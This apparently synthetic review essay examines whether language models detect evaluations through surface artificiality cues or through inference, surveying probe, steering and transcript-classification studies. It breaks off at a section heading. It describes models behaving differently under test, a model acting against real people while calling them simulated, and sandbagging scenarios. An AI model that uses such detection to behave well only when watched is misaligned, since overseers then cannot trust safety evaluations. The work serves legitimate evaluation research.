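# Whether a language model's sense of "real, not a test" rests on surface signs of artificiality

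## The claim and the two readings

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to recognise a test, whether or not it says so. Developers and outside institutes test models before release and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. They assume that a model behaves in a test much as it does in deployment, or ordinary use. A model that can tell the two apart may behave better or worse in the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it recognises a test of its conduct, or badly because it recognises a simulation in which its actions have no effect.

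Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, located activity inside models that goes with awareness of a test. They found that raising or lowering this activity affected safety-related behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests. Here, "test signal" means any internal state that is high when a model classifies its situation as a test and low when it classifies the situation as real. It is much less clear what a model computes this signal from.

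### One signal, two accounts of its source

A model may have a single abstract "test or real" signal and still compute it from the surface marks of artificial scenarios. These are compatible because the surface marks concern what in the input raises the signal, while its abstractness concerns how it then affects what the model writes, what it refuses and whether it mentions a test.

Evidence that a model makes general use of its test signal downstream does not show what the signal is based on. A bank, for example, may use one fraud score to decide when to block cards, hold transfers and phone customers, which are all sensible responses to fraud. But the score may depend almost entirely on whether a purchase was made abroad. Someone who studied only the bank's responses would conclude that the score detects fraud, when it mostly detects foreign purchases.

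On the cue-matching reading, the test signal is a learned match to surface markers that accompanied synthetic scenarios in training. These markers, called artificiality cues, are properties of an input that suggest somebody made it up, such as placeholder names, a multiple-choice layout or implausibly neat stakes. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment with harmful and harmless prompts in different writing styles, in which models learned to rely on the style to act safely under test and unsafely otherwise. The experiment shows that researchers can deliberately train a model to match cues, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training does the same.

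On the inference reading, the test signal is a judgement about how the situation came about, and any relevant evidence can change it. Nadeau argues for something close to this in *AI pulls back the curtain*. He holds that models have learned a general scepticism which they apply in situations quite new to them, and that a model sometimes combines the observation that an input is fake with facts about itself to work out who faked it and why. He also grants that the fakes in his examples would probably look obvious to a human, so a model could have noticed them by matching a cue, even though working out their purpose is clearly inference.

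The two readings make different predictions when a message's appearance doesn't match its origin. Suppose a message contains placeholder names and a suspiciously tidy problem, but the model has good evidence that a real company sent it. If the model's signal for being tested only tracks surface cues, it stays high because the cues are still there, whereas a signal based on inference should fall.

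The two readings are the ends of a scale. A detector that infers where an input came from must still start from something in the input, and a placeholder name is good evidence. In most situations, a detector that matches thousands of markers and combinations of markers would be hard to tell from one that reasons. Detectors along the scale differ in how wide a range of evidence can change their signal, and in whether one piece of evidence can cancel another.

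*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) offers some evidence that larger models rely less on surface signs when judging whether a prompt is a test. Singh and Chaudhary asked six small open models to classify prompts as test or deployment and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), formatting and synthetic-looking inputs made up over 90% of the stated reasons. In models with around 12 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%, while memory of known benchmarks and reasoning about the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%. They also estimated how much each token, or word fragment, contributed to the classification. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in the smaller of two related models and about 45% in the larger.

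Both results fit a shift towards inference, but neither is strong evidence for it. Singh and Chaudhary caution that a model's stated reasons may not reflect its computation. Remembering a benchmark is also a kind of matching, and matching many weak markers would also spread the contribution over many tokens.

One transcript from *EvalDetectBench* illustrates the difficulty. The task, taken from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, asked for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and included the sentence "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both treated that sentence as decisive and classed the transcript as artificial. GPT-5.4 classed it as practical, on the grounds that real work is also reviewed. GPT-5.4's answer was wrong, but it looks more like inference because it weighed one piece of evidence against another. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to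 where a detector falls on the scale.

### Three properties that usually occur together

"Test" can refer to at least three properties: the scenario is made up, somebody is scoring the model, or the model's actions have no consequences outside the exercise. A typical benchmark question has all three and a typical user's request has none, so a model that learned from such examples could track any one of them and appear to track the others.

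A scenario can be made up, scored, or free of real consequences, and in each pair of these properties, one can be present without the other. A developer may build a mock help desk for a model to practise in without keeping score. A firm may audit live work by grading answers that went to its actual customers, so the work is scored and the consequences are real. A made-up exercise may also run on real systems. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran a cyber evaluation from which models could reach the live internet. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, acted against real people there while describing them as simulated.

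The two properties may also have opposite effects on behaviour. A model that believes it is being scored has a reason to behave well, but if it believes its actions will have no real-world consequences, it loses a reason to refuse. Abdelnabi and Salem warn that models may comply more readily with harmful prompts when such consequences seem absent. If a single number measures both beliefs, it will be hard to predict behaviour from it.

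Existing measures differ in whether they separate recognizing an evaluation from recognizing an artificial scenario. The scoring rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) combines the two by counting any remark about a sandbox or a simulated environment as evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses a language model to judge other models' reasoning, and records recognition of an evaluation separately from recognition of a hypothetical scenario.

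The distinction affects measurements of evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues asked models, among other things, whether an interaction came from a benchmark or a production setting, and whether its motivation was to get a practical task done or to measure performance. On the same transcripts from a software-engineering benchmark, GPT-5.4 gave the "test" answer more than 89% of the time when asked about origin and at most 5% of the time when asked about motivation. Someone who asked only about motivation would conclude that GPT-5.4 has almost no evaluation awareness on these transcripts.

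*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to shut down into recorded sessions, some from benchmarks and others from developers' actual work, and observed whether models complied. Outside judges recognised the tests significantly less often in the developers' sessions. Both kinds of session were tests and used the same six requests, so the judges seem to have responded mainly to how much of the material was artificial. This fits cue matching well but does not rule out inference, since a reasoner also has less evidence of a test when most of what it sees is real.

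### Probes, steering, features and AUROC

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the evaluator activations from the user activations, averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to length one to get a direction *v*. For a new prompt with activations *a*, the score is the dot product *a · v*, and a low score puts the prompt on the evaluator side. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also work on real-world test and deployment prompts. A probe that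 works well shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. If the test prompts also share a format that the real ones lack, the probe may be detecting only the format.

Steering adds or removes a direction in a model's activations while it runs, to see how its behaviour changes. Heidari and colleagues found that their probe's score barely predicted whether a model would mention a test. Across six models the rank correlation stayed below 0.19, about what a random direction gives. Yet steering along the same direction raised a judge's rating of such mentions by roughly 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model. The steering result shows how the signal affects behaviour but not what feeds it, because the experimenter sets the signal by hand and bypasses whatever part of the model normally sets it.

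A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a very large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds a model's activations from a small number of them at a time. Unlike someone building a probe, researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. They usually label a feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it. The label is therefore a summary of examples, and it may be broader or narrower than what the feature responds to.

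AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, here tests and real conversations. It is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two tests score 0.9 and 0.6 and two real conversations score 0.7 and 0.2. The test scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.1 to all of them would not change it, and a model can have a high AUROC while labeling many real conversations as tests.

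### Asking models to classify transcripts

The most widely applicable way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. This requires no access to the model's internals. Needham and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of this kind in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split evenly between tests and deployment and between plain chat and agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Nine models classified each transcript under five wordings of the question, and two human reviewers did the same task.

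The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall. It scored 0.95 on agentic transcripts, compared with 0.996 for the human reviewers. On chat, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, compared with 0.81 for the humans. Models also guessed "test" more often than the data justified. Their explanations fell under both readings. Some pointed to formatting or synthetic web pages, some named the benchmark, and some cited the researchers' question as the sign of a test.

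*EvalDetectBench*, from September 2026, updates the method. Li and colleagues assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment, and wrote or adapted 20 closed questions. No single set of questions suits every model, so for each model they chose the combination of up to five questions that worked best on a fifth of the data. A transcript's score is the fraction of those questions for which the model's answer indicates a test. Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. These values are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones because the transcripts and questions changed.

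All 12 models came out between April 2025 and March 2026, so the range probably understates what the newest systems can do. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because its awareness of the simulation was too high for them to trust the results.

A side finding in *EvalDetectBench* bears on the two readings. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions in which the assistant's replies came from one of six models. None of these sessions was a test, but the judges answered "test" about half the time. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most real, by a gap of about 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed the original reply and let each judge write its own, the order reversed, and the Claude users' tasks looked the most like tests. An assistant's prose style has almost no bearing on whether a session is real,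 so the fact that it can outweigh the content of the task is fairly good evidence of surface matching, at least when a model is judging somebody else's transcript. The effect is moderate, since the identity of the writer accounts for about 11% of the variance in the scores.

Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on the ability. They reason that a model that cannot tell a test from real use when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. The bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. Mentioning evaluation in the question may also raise the model's suspicion. This does not affect AUROC if suspicion rises equally for every transcript, but it does if suspicion rises more for ambiguous real ones. A correct answer also does not show what evidence the model used, whatever method the researcher used to obtain it.

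Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish recognising a test by its environment, such as unconvincing users or tool outputs, from recognising it by its task. They took ordinary coding tasks from their institute's real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and reran them in a simulated copy of that environment. When models had to say which of two transcripts was the evaluation, the best model was right only 62% of the time. The researchers then used the same simulation for tasks that offered a chance to sabotage safety research. Every model they tried on this comparison picked these out as more test-like than the real sessions, so the opportunity to misbehave stood out even though the simulation was convincing.

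### A real situation unlike the training data

Better simulation cannot remove this kind of recognition. Souly and colleagues observe that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not perform in deployment today, so a model could reasonably suspect a test whenever it is given one. An unusual scenario seems to have a similar effect. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, and Fortune (2025) reported that it did so especially when scenarios were unusual.

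A real opportunity is a situation outside any test in which misbehaviour would succeed and have consequences. The first one a model encounters may well involve unusual access and high stakes, and it may resemble nothing in the model's training except the tests. The test signal could then wrongly mark it as a test. A cue-matcher would make this mistake because the features match, and a reasoner could make it too if it knew that nearly every such situation so far had been staged.

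The opportunity might also resemble neither benchmarks nor everyday requests. A detector that learned to tell those two apart will still return a value for it, but its training doesn't determine what that value should be. How the model would act on that value depends on what it has learned to do in situations it takes for tests.

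## Probes for "being tested" and the formatting of benchmarks

Much of the evidence that models represent tests and real use differently comes from linear probes. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) developed a method that several later studies used. They gave Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with Yes and No as options. They ran each question twice, once with Yes filled in as the assistant's answer and once with No. At each of the model's 80 layers, they took the activations at the answer letter and subtracted the average for No from the average for Yes to get a direction.

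To score a new prompt, Nguyen and colleagues projected the activations of every token onto this direction and averaged the results. They chose the layer and cut-off that best separated the prompts in one part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels each prompt as coming from testing or deployment. Layer 23 did best, with an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction at that layer reached 0.517, prompt length alone 0.584, and a count of special characters 0.598. They concluded that the probe had learned something meaningful about evaluation rather than an incidental property of the prompts.

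Another of their probes, trained on 612 true-or-false questions about simple facts, makes that conclusion doubtful because it reached 0.795 on the same SAD prompts. It separated tests from real requests almost as well as the probe trained on questions about evaluation, so the separation may not involve any concept of being tested. The random direction was also a weak baseline, because the researchers picked the best of 80 layers for the trained probe and tried the random direction only at that layer.

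Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four collections of prompts that researchers use to test models for deception. It scored the following shares as test-like:

- 100% of Insider Trading, in which an automated stock trader has acted on an illegal tip and must report to its manager
- 94.2% of Sandbagging, in which the model has instructions to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects
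- 80.6% of Roleplaying, in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie
- 37.0% of AI Liar, which consists of short scenarios that reward lying

The control prompts, short everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, scored clearly more like deployment. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that current deception tests already look artificial to models.

The low figure for AI Liar is hard to reconcile with that explanation. In one of its prompts, the model plays a doctor who badly needs a high reward and will get it if the patient picks the treatment with the worse record. This scenario is very contrived, yet the collection scored as the least test-like of the four. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its entries are concise and resemble real situations. Judging by the doctor prompt, the conciseness probably matters more. The Sandbagging prompts, by contrast, list four options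 and ask for a single letter between answer tags.

Their own reading of the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts supports the same conclusion. Prompts on the test side often had more structure and formatting. Some real requests, such as one for the three least common values in a list, were also on that side because they looked like benchmark mathematics.

The researchers also tested whether the probe's direction affected the model's behaviour. They told the model that evaluators would judge it dangerous and shut it down if it showed too much hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy on such questions fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Adding a short statement to the prompt that the model was now in deployment and need not worry about a shutdown recovered 83% of it. This statement removed the threat as well as the test, so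 it doesn't isolate the effect of the model's belief about testing. But the result does show that a claim about the model's situation could change its behaviour a great deal, and that this probe captured little of whatever the model used to make that change.

### Does the signal grow with model size?

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues applied the same method to 15 open models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They built the probes from the same 203 questions, scored them on the same part of SAD, and reported that evaluation awareness rises with model size along a power law. Because the probes are built the same way, any doubt about what Nguyen's direction represents also applies to the scaling result.

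The way they measured awareness is also a problem. For each model, they reported the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers. An AUROC of 0.2 means that the probe usually ranks real requests as more test-like than tests, but this measure treats it the same as an AUROC of 0.8. Larger models also generally have more layers, so taking the maximum over layers gives them more chances at a high score.

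Judging a probe by how far its AUROC is from 0.5 can hide the fact that it ranks the two groups the wrong way round. In Singh and Chaudhary's results for Phi-3-Medium, a Microsoft model, the AUROC was 0.22 at layer 19 and 0.73 at layer 39, so layer 19 would count as the better detector despite its reversed ranking. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) explains that the sign is so unreliable because the direction comes from activations at an answer letter, while the score averages over all the words of a prompt. A high score therefore need not mean "more like a test".

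Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of their main analysis because its results did not follow the trend, which they attributed to earlier exposure to benchmarks. Manek included six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and found no sign that the models had memorised the SAD items. The Qwen models' best AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Google's Gemma 2 family, it fell with size, from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586. The highest value, 0.873, came from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. When Manek asked that model directly whether prompts were tests, it did no better than guessing.

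Manek also found that probes worked best in one of the first few layers of the two largest Qwen models, but near the end of the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly and make it available earlier. Surface features seem at least as good an explanation. In its first few layers, a model has done little beyond processing individual tokens and their neighbours, so a signal that is clearest there is more likely to reflect vocabulary or layout than a judgement about where the prompt came from.

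When Chaudhary and colleagues changed GPT-OSS-20B's chat template, the fixed text that marks where each message begins and ends, the probe's best score changed substantially.

### Putting real requests into benchmark format

None of these studies separates being a test from looking like one. Benchmark questions have rigid layouts that most real requests lack. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tries to separate the two by varying context and format independently. Context is the prompt's purpose, either to test a model or to help a user. Format is its layout, either benchmark-style or free-form. Combining them gives four groups of prompts.

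Two of the groups are the usual ones, tests in benchmark format and real requests in free form. Devbunova took the tests from MMLU and ARC, which are largely multiple-choice exams, and from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The real requests are the first messages from conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT.

Devbunova had to construct the other two groups. The free-form tests were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversation. To produce real requests in benchmark format, Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3, a language model, sort the ShareGPT messages by the kind of reasoning they required and then rewrite the suitable ones. A message sorted under MMLU became a question with exactly four options. Devbunova instructed DeepSeek-V3 to keep the original intent, leave out the answer and add no mention of evaluation. This step,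 the format transplant, reverses the more common practice of rewriting a test to look like real use.

A probe could have told the benchmark questions from the ShareGPT messages by length alone, because the questions had a median of 248 characters and the messages 113. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bands by length and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each band, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. The rewritten prompts were still slightly longer, and the MuTual lines were shorter.

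DeepSeek-V3 had also filled in an answer by mistake in some rewrites. The probe classed 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers and 94–95% afterwards, so the answers had reduced the measured effect of format.

The probe was a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. Devbunova trained one version in what she calls the standard way, to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary ShareGPT messages. She trained a second, "paired" version on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of each group that the probes classed as evaluation at layer 24.

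| Group of prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's labels matched the format of the prompts almost perfectly. It classed 94.5% of the real requests as evaluation when they were formatted like benchmark questions, and none of the conversational test items. These figures hardly changed between layers 8 and 31. Rewriting the ShareGPT messages in a formal, academic style without changing their layout left the share classed as evaluation at about 0%, so the probe seems to have responded to the template rather than to stiff or impersonal language.

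This doesn't directly refute Nguyen and colleagues, whose probe was built from pairs of identical questions with different answers and averaged over all tokens. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) later ran probes of Nguyen's type on Devbunova's four groups, using ten Gemma models. The AUROC was 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer, but 0.46 to 0.60 when averaged over all layers. So probes of this type still find some information that separates the labels in Devbunova's groups, though choosing the best layer after the fact makes it look stronger than it is.

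### Are the probe's errors really errors?

Devbunova's labels record where a prompt came from, which the prompt itself may not reveal. When DeepSeek-V3 turns a user's question about history into a four-option quiz item, no trace of the user remains. Users rarely write to an assistant in that form, so anyone who saw only the rewritten text would reasonably guess that it came from a test. The opening line of a dialogue, however, gives no reason to suspect a test. A careful reasoner could therefore produce nearly the same pattern as the standard probe.

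The labels also depend on the assumption that a text is, by itself, either a test or not. A student who pastes an MMLU question into a chat window is asking for help, even though the wording is identical to the benchmark's. Whether the question is a test depends on who sent it and what they'll do with the answer, and a probe can't determine either from the question alone.

The format transplant gives strong evidence that a probe trained on benchmarks and chat messages can reach almost perfect accuracy by detecting only layout. It gives much weaker evidence about the model's own test signal, because the rewritten prompts contain no evidence of their origin that conflicts with their format. Without that conflict, we can't tell whether the model is matching cues or inferring where a prompt came from.

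### What the paired probe may have learned

Devbunova interprets the paired probe's success as showing that a context signal can be detected once format no longer reveals the answer, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. If Devbunova's interpretation is right, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would represent evaluation in some way that doesn't depend on layout, which would favour the inference reading.

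Each of the four groups of text came from its own source, so the probe could succeed by learning to recognise and label each group. Every free-form test item was a line from MuTual, and every real request in benchmark format was a question DeepSeek-V3 had written from a user's message. MuTual lines are fragments of conversation between people, whereas ShareGPT messages are mostly requests to an assistant. DeepSeek-V3's questions probably also differ from exam questions in topic and wording.

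If the four kinds of text form four tight clusters in a model's activations, a linear probe can learn almost any assignment of labels to them, including a meaningless one. In three dimensions, a flat plane can divide four points into any two groups, as long as the points don't all lie in one plane, and the activations at one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model have thousands of dimensions. A useful control would be to label benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages "1" and the other two groups "0". If a probe learned that labelling equally well, the original probe's success would be weak evidence about context.

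The train-test split doesn't help, because Devbunova trained the paired probe on 80% of the pooled prompts and tested it on the other 20%, so every test prompt came from a source that was also in the training data. The standard probe had a harder test, since two of its four groups were not in its training data. The rows of the table are therefore not a fair comparison of the two probes.

Nayan and colleagues provide some evidence that models represent such differences between sources. In Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, they found a sparse autoencoder feature whose average activation was 12.3 on the genuine benchmark questions, 1.7 on the ShareGPT messages in benchmark format, and 0.04 on the MuTual lines. Such a feature could help a probe distinguish a real exam question from DeepSeek-V3's imitation, but it would not work as a general sign of evaluation because it barely activates on the other test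 items. Gemma-3-1B-Instruct is a different and smaller model, so the result shows only that the simpler explanation is plausible.

Devbunova tried both probes on 920 prompts from two new sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, which are collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. Neither probe classed any of the prompts as evaluation. A probe that detects evaluation in general should have caught at least some of them, so this counts against the claim that the paired probe learned to do so. However, an 8-billion-parameter model may not recognise these prompts as tests, since real users sometimes make harmful requests too.

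The result also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that safety tests look like tests. Nguyen's probe flagged most of the prompts in three of its four deception collections, while Devbunova's probes flagged no safety prompts at all. The models, probes and datasets all differ, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other, but format could explain both. AdvBench and most of HarmBench consist of plain requests without options or answer tags, whereas the deception collections contain long scripted scenarios and multiple-choice questions. Anyone who thinks the probes detect evaluation itself would have to explain why a stock trader's report looks like a test but a bare request for dangerous instructions doesn't.

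Heidari and colleagues avoid part of the problem by building their probe from prompts that differ only in whether they announce a user or an evaluator. But they tested the probe by comparing WildChat, a collection of real user messages, with MASK, a benchmark of honesty. Each class came from a single source, so dataset origin could again explain a good score. They also found that a base model, trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, already separates the two classes to some extent, as one would expect if the probe draws partly on differences between genres of text. The separation improved after the models learned from example conversations, which could happen whether the probe detects genre or a sense of being tested.

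### Asking 37 open models

Nayan and colleagues extended the comparison from probes to models' own answers. They asked 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters whether each of 500 chat transcripts from Needham's 2025 collection came from an evaluation. Of the 37 models, 24 did significantly better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators.

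Instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, made more difference than size. It added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.07. Letting models reason at length before answering brought no reliable gain. That last result doesn't rule out inference, but one might expect a signal that depends on weighing evidence to improve with longer reasoning.

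They then asked the models the same question about 5,733 prompts from Devbunova's design. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.644 to 0.491. Like the standard probe, both models relied on the prompts' format, correctly classifying more than 90% of the genuine benchmark questions but almost none of the real requests in benchmark format.

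Even 0.622 probably overstates what these models can do. It came from Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, one of the smallest models in the study, and the next best score among the representative results was 0.554. Among 32 models on a task that most cannot do, one is likely to stand out by luck or for an irrelevant reason. The earlier doubt about the labels also applies here. Without a human score on the same prompts, it is hard to know how much of the drop is due to the models' weakness and how much is due to prompts that no longer contain the answer.

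### What it means for a probe to survive a rewrite

Nayan and colleagues, however, report a result that seems to favour a deeper representation. They changed the SAD prompts in ways that made models answer worse, but a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct still separated tests from real requests almost perfectly. They conclude that the changes destroy the model's answer but leave its internal distinction intact.

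| Text added to every SAD item | Accuracy of the model's answers | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 0.996 |
| Instructions to reply in a fixed format and show reasoning | 51.0% | 0.983 |
| A statement that the assistant is undergoing testing | 42.7% | 0.991 |
| The same statement, with a warning that training could alter the AI's values | 33.8% | 0.991 |

These changes added the same fixed text to every item, whether it came from a test or a user, and left the item itself alone. The probe could therefore still use any difference in vocabulary, topic or layout between the two classes. The result shows that the added text did not scramble this information inside the model. It does not show that the information concerns evaluation, because the surface differences that might explain the result remained. Devbunova's transplant tests this more strictly because it changes the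 property that usually separates the classes.

In another condition, Nayan and colleagues reworded the items, using whichever of three neutral paraphrases a language model judged best. Accuracy fell significantly in 13 of 36 models. But their detailed probe results cover only the versions with added text, so it is unclear whether the near-perfect separation would survive even a mild paraphrase.

When the added text stated that the assistant was being tested, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct answered "test" 42 percentage points more often. Its accuracy rose by 27.5 points on the test items and fell by 57 points on the real ones. The scoring counts "test" answers on real items as errors because it labels each item by its origin, but a model that has just read that it is being tested has some reason to answer "test".

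On that view, the model's answers changed with a statement about the situation, while the probe kept tracking the source of the text. If so, the probe is a poor guide to what the model takes its situation to be, however stable it is. The statement can't explain everything, since a general drift towards "test" would lower accuracy only to 50%. Accuracy fell to 33.8%, which means the model had begun to say "test" more often for real requests than for actual tests, and the reason for that is unclear.

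Nayan and colleagues also give 0.86 as the highest AUROC for their linear probes, which looks inconsistent with 0.98 and above. The two figures come from different kinds of probe on different models:

- For the figures above 0.98, the researchers trained a logistic regression on SAD prompts and tested it on other SAD prompts. The probe could use any difference between SAD's two classes.
- For 0.86, they took a direction from question pairs like Nguyen's and applied it to SAD without further training. The figure is the best layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which did better than any other model.

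On Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the model behind the higher figures, the transferred direction reached 0.707 at its best layer. The gap between 0.707 and 0.996 roughly indicates how much a probe gains from training on the dataset it is scored on. Much of that gain may well come from properties of SAD that have nothing to do with being tested. The modest transferred figure is the more relevant one for evaluation awareness.

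The transferred probes also kept most of their accuracy when the researchers added the fixed texts. Across ten Gemma models, average AUROC rose by 0.004 to 0.021, although it changed by as much as 0.137 in individual models. This supports the claim that the added text does not change the internal distinction, though again the items themselves had not changed.

### Steering, features and six measures

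Nayan and colleagues also steered along the transferred direction. Steering at a single layer changed almost nothing, but steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15 together changed its results on three tasks. Steering towards "evaluation" made the model worse at telling test transcripts from real ones (AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.552). On SAD, it made the model label every deployment prompt an evaluation. On HarmBench, it raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while steering towards "deployment" made the model safer.

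They report that random directions of the same size reproduced none of these effects. Their figures for the push towards "evaluation" on the transcripts are consistent with this, since the random direction left the AUROC at 0.685. But in the opposite push, the random direction lowered the AUROC to 0.608, almost as far as the learned direction did (0.601), so most of that effect may come from disturbing the model at three layers at once.

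The HarmBench result runs against a common worry that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues also tested the effect of describing the situation in words to 35 models. Telling models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Mentioning a grader therefore made models safer on average, whereas steering one model with the "evaluation" direction made it less safe. One possible explanation is that the direction has more to do with a scenario being unreal than with someone scoring it. This is only tentative, because the comparison is between one steered model and an average of many.

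In a small pilot with Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, the researchers looked for sparse autoencoder features that matched the probe's direction. No feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Features on the evaluation side corresponded to digits and capital letters, and many of the features that differed most between tests and real requests also corresponded to formatting. This fits cue matching, but one would most expect cue matching in a model with only 1 billion parameters. The low similarities are also compatible with a concept that the model spreads over many features.

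Nayan and colleagues tested whether six measures of evaluation awareness were correlated across the models. Only one of the 15 pairs correlated significantly. Models that were better at classifying transcripts changed their response to harmful requests less when the framing changed, with a rank correlation of −0.79 that held after controlling for model size. Skill at classifying transcripts had almost no relation to performance on Devbunova's four groups (−0.18) or to the strength of the probe (−0.11).

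Nayan and colleagues infer from the low correlations that evaluation awareness is not one capability. The correlations are a reason not to treat a high probe score as a proxy for what a model can recognise or how it will act, but they are weaker evidence that the underlying abilities are separate. Most models scored close to chance on the four groups, and a measure on which nearly all the scores are noise would correlate only weakly with the others even if the abilities were related.

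## A model taught a new sign of evaluation

Researchers can separate being a test from looking like one by teaching a model a new sign of evaluation, because they then know how the sign got its meaning. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code differently under evaluation and to treat an invented company's name as proof of an evaluation. They then tested whether a steering direction taken from the model before this training could cancel the name's effect. If it can, the new sign may be acting through a general signal of being tested that the model already had.

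### Two stages of training

Hua and colleagues used Llama Nemotron 49B, an open reasoning model from Nvidia. In the first stage, they continued its training on synthetic documents, which describe invented facts as if they were true. Kroiz, Kocher and Hua, in *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, list the three traits that the training was meant to produce:

- The model writes Python type hints during evaluation but not in deployment.
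- It uses emojis with real users but not with evaluators.
- It treats every interaction with Wood Labs, a fictional evaluation company, as an evaluation, whatever else the context suggests.

Type hints are optional notes in code that state what kind of data a function takes and returns. They are easy to count and have nothing to do with safety, so a change in how often a model writes them is unlikely to come from its safety training.

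Kroiz and colleagues found that, after training on the documents alone, the model often failed to recognise an evaluation when the system prompt mentioned Wood Labs but the user's message suggested deployment. The second stage addressed this through expert iteration, in which researchers sample a model's answers, keep those that show the desired behaviour and train the model on them. The aim was for the model to keep writing type hints for Wood Labs even if the user said the model was now deployed.

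*Some short prompts can still trick an eval-aware model organism* reports that, on 128 coding prompts, the trained model put type hints on 82% of function arguments and return values when Wood Labs was in the system prompt and 26% when it wasn't. UK AISI found that the original Nemotron used type hints at a rate of about 11% or 12%, whether it was told it was in evaluation or deployment. So the link between evaluation and type hints came almost entirely from the training.

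### A direction from before the training

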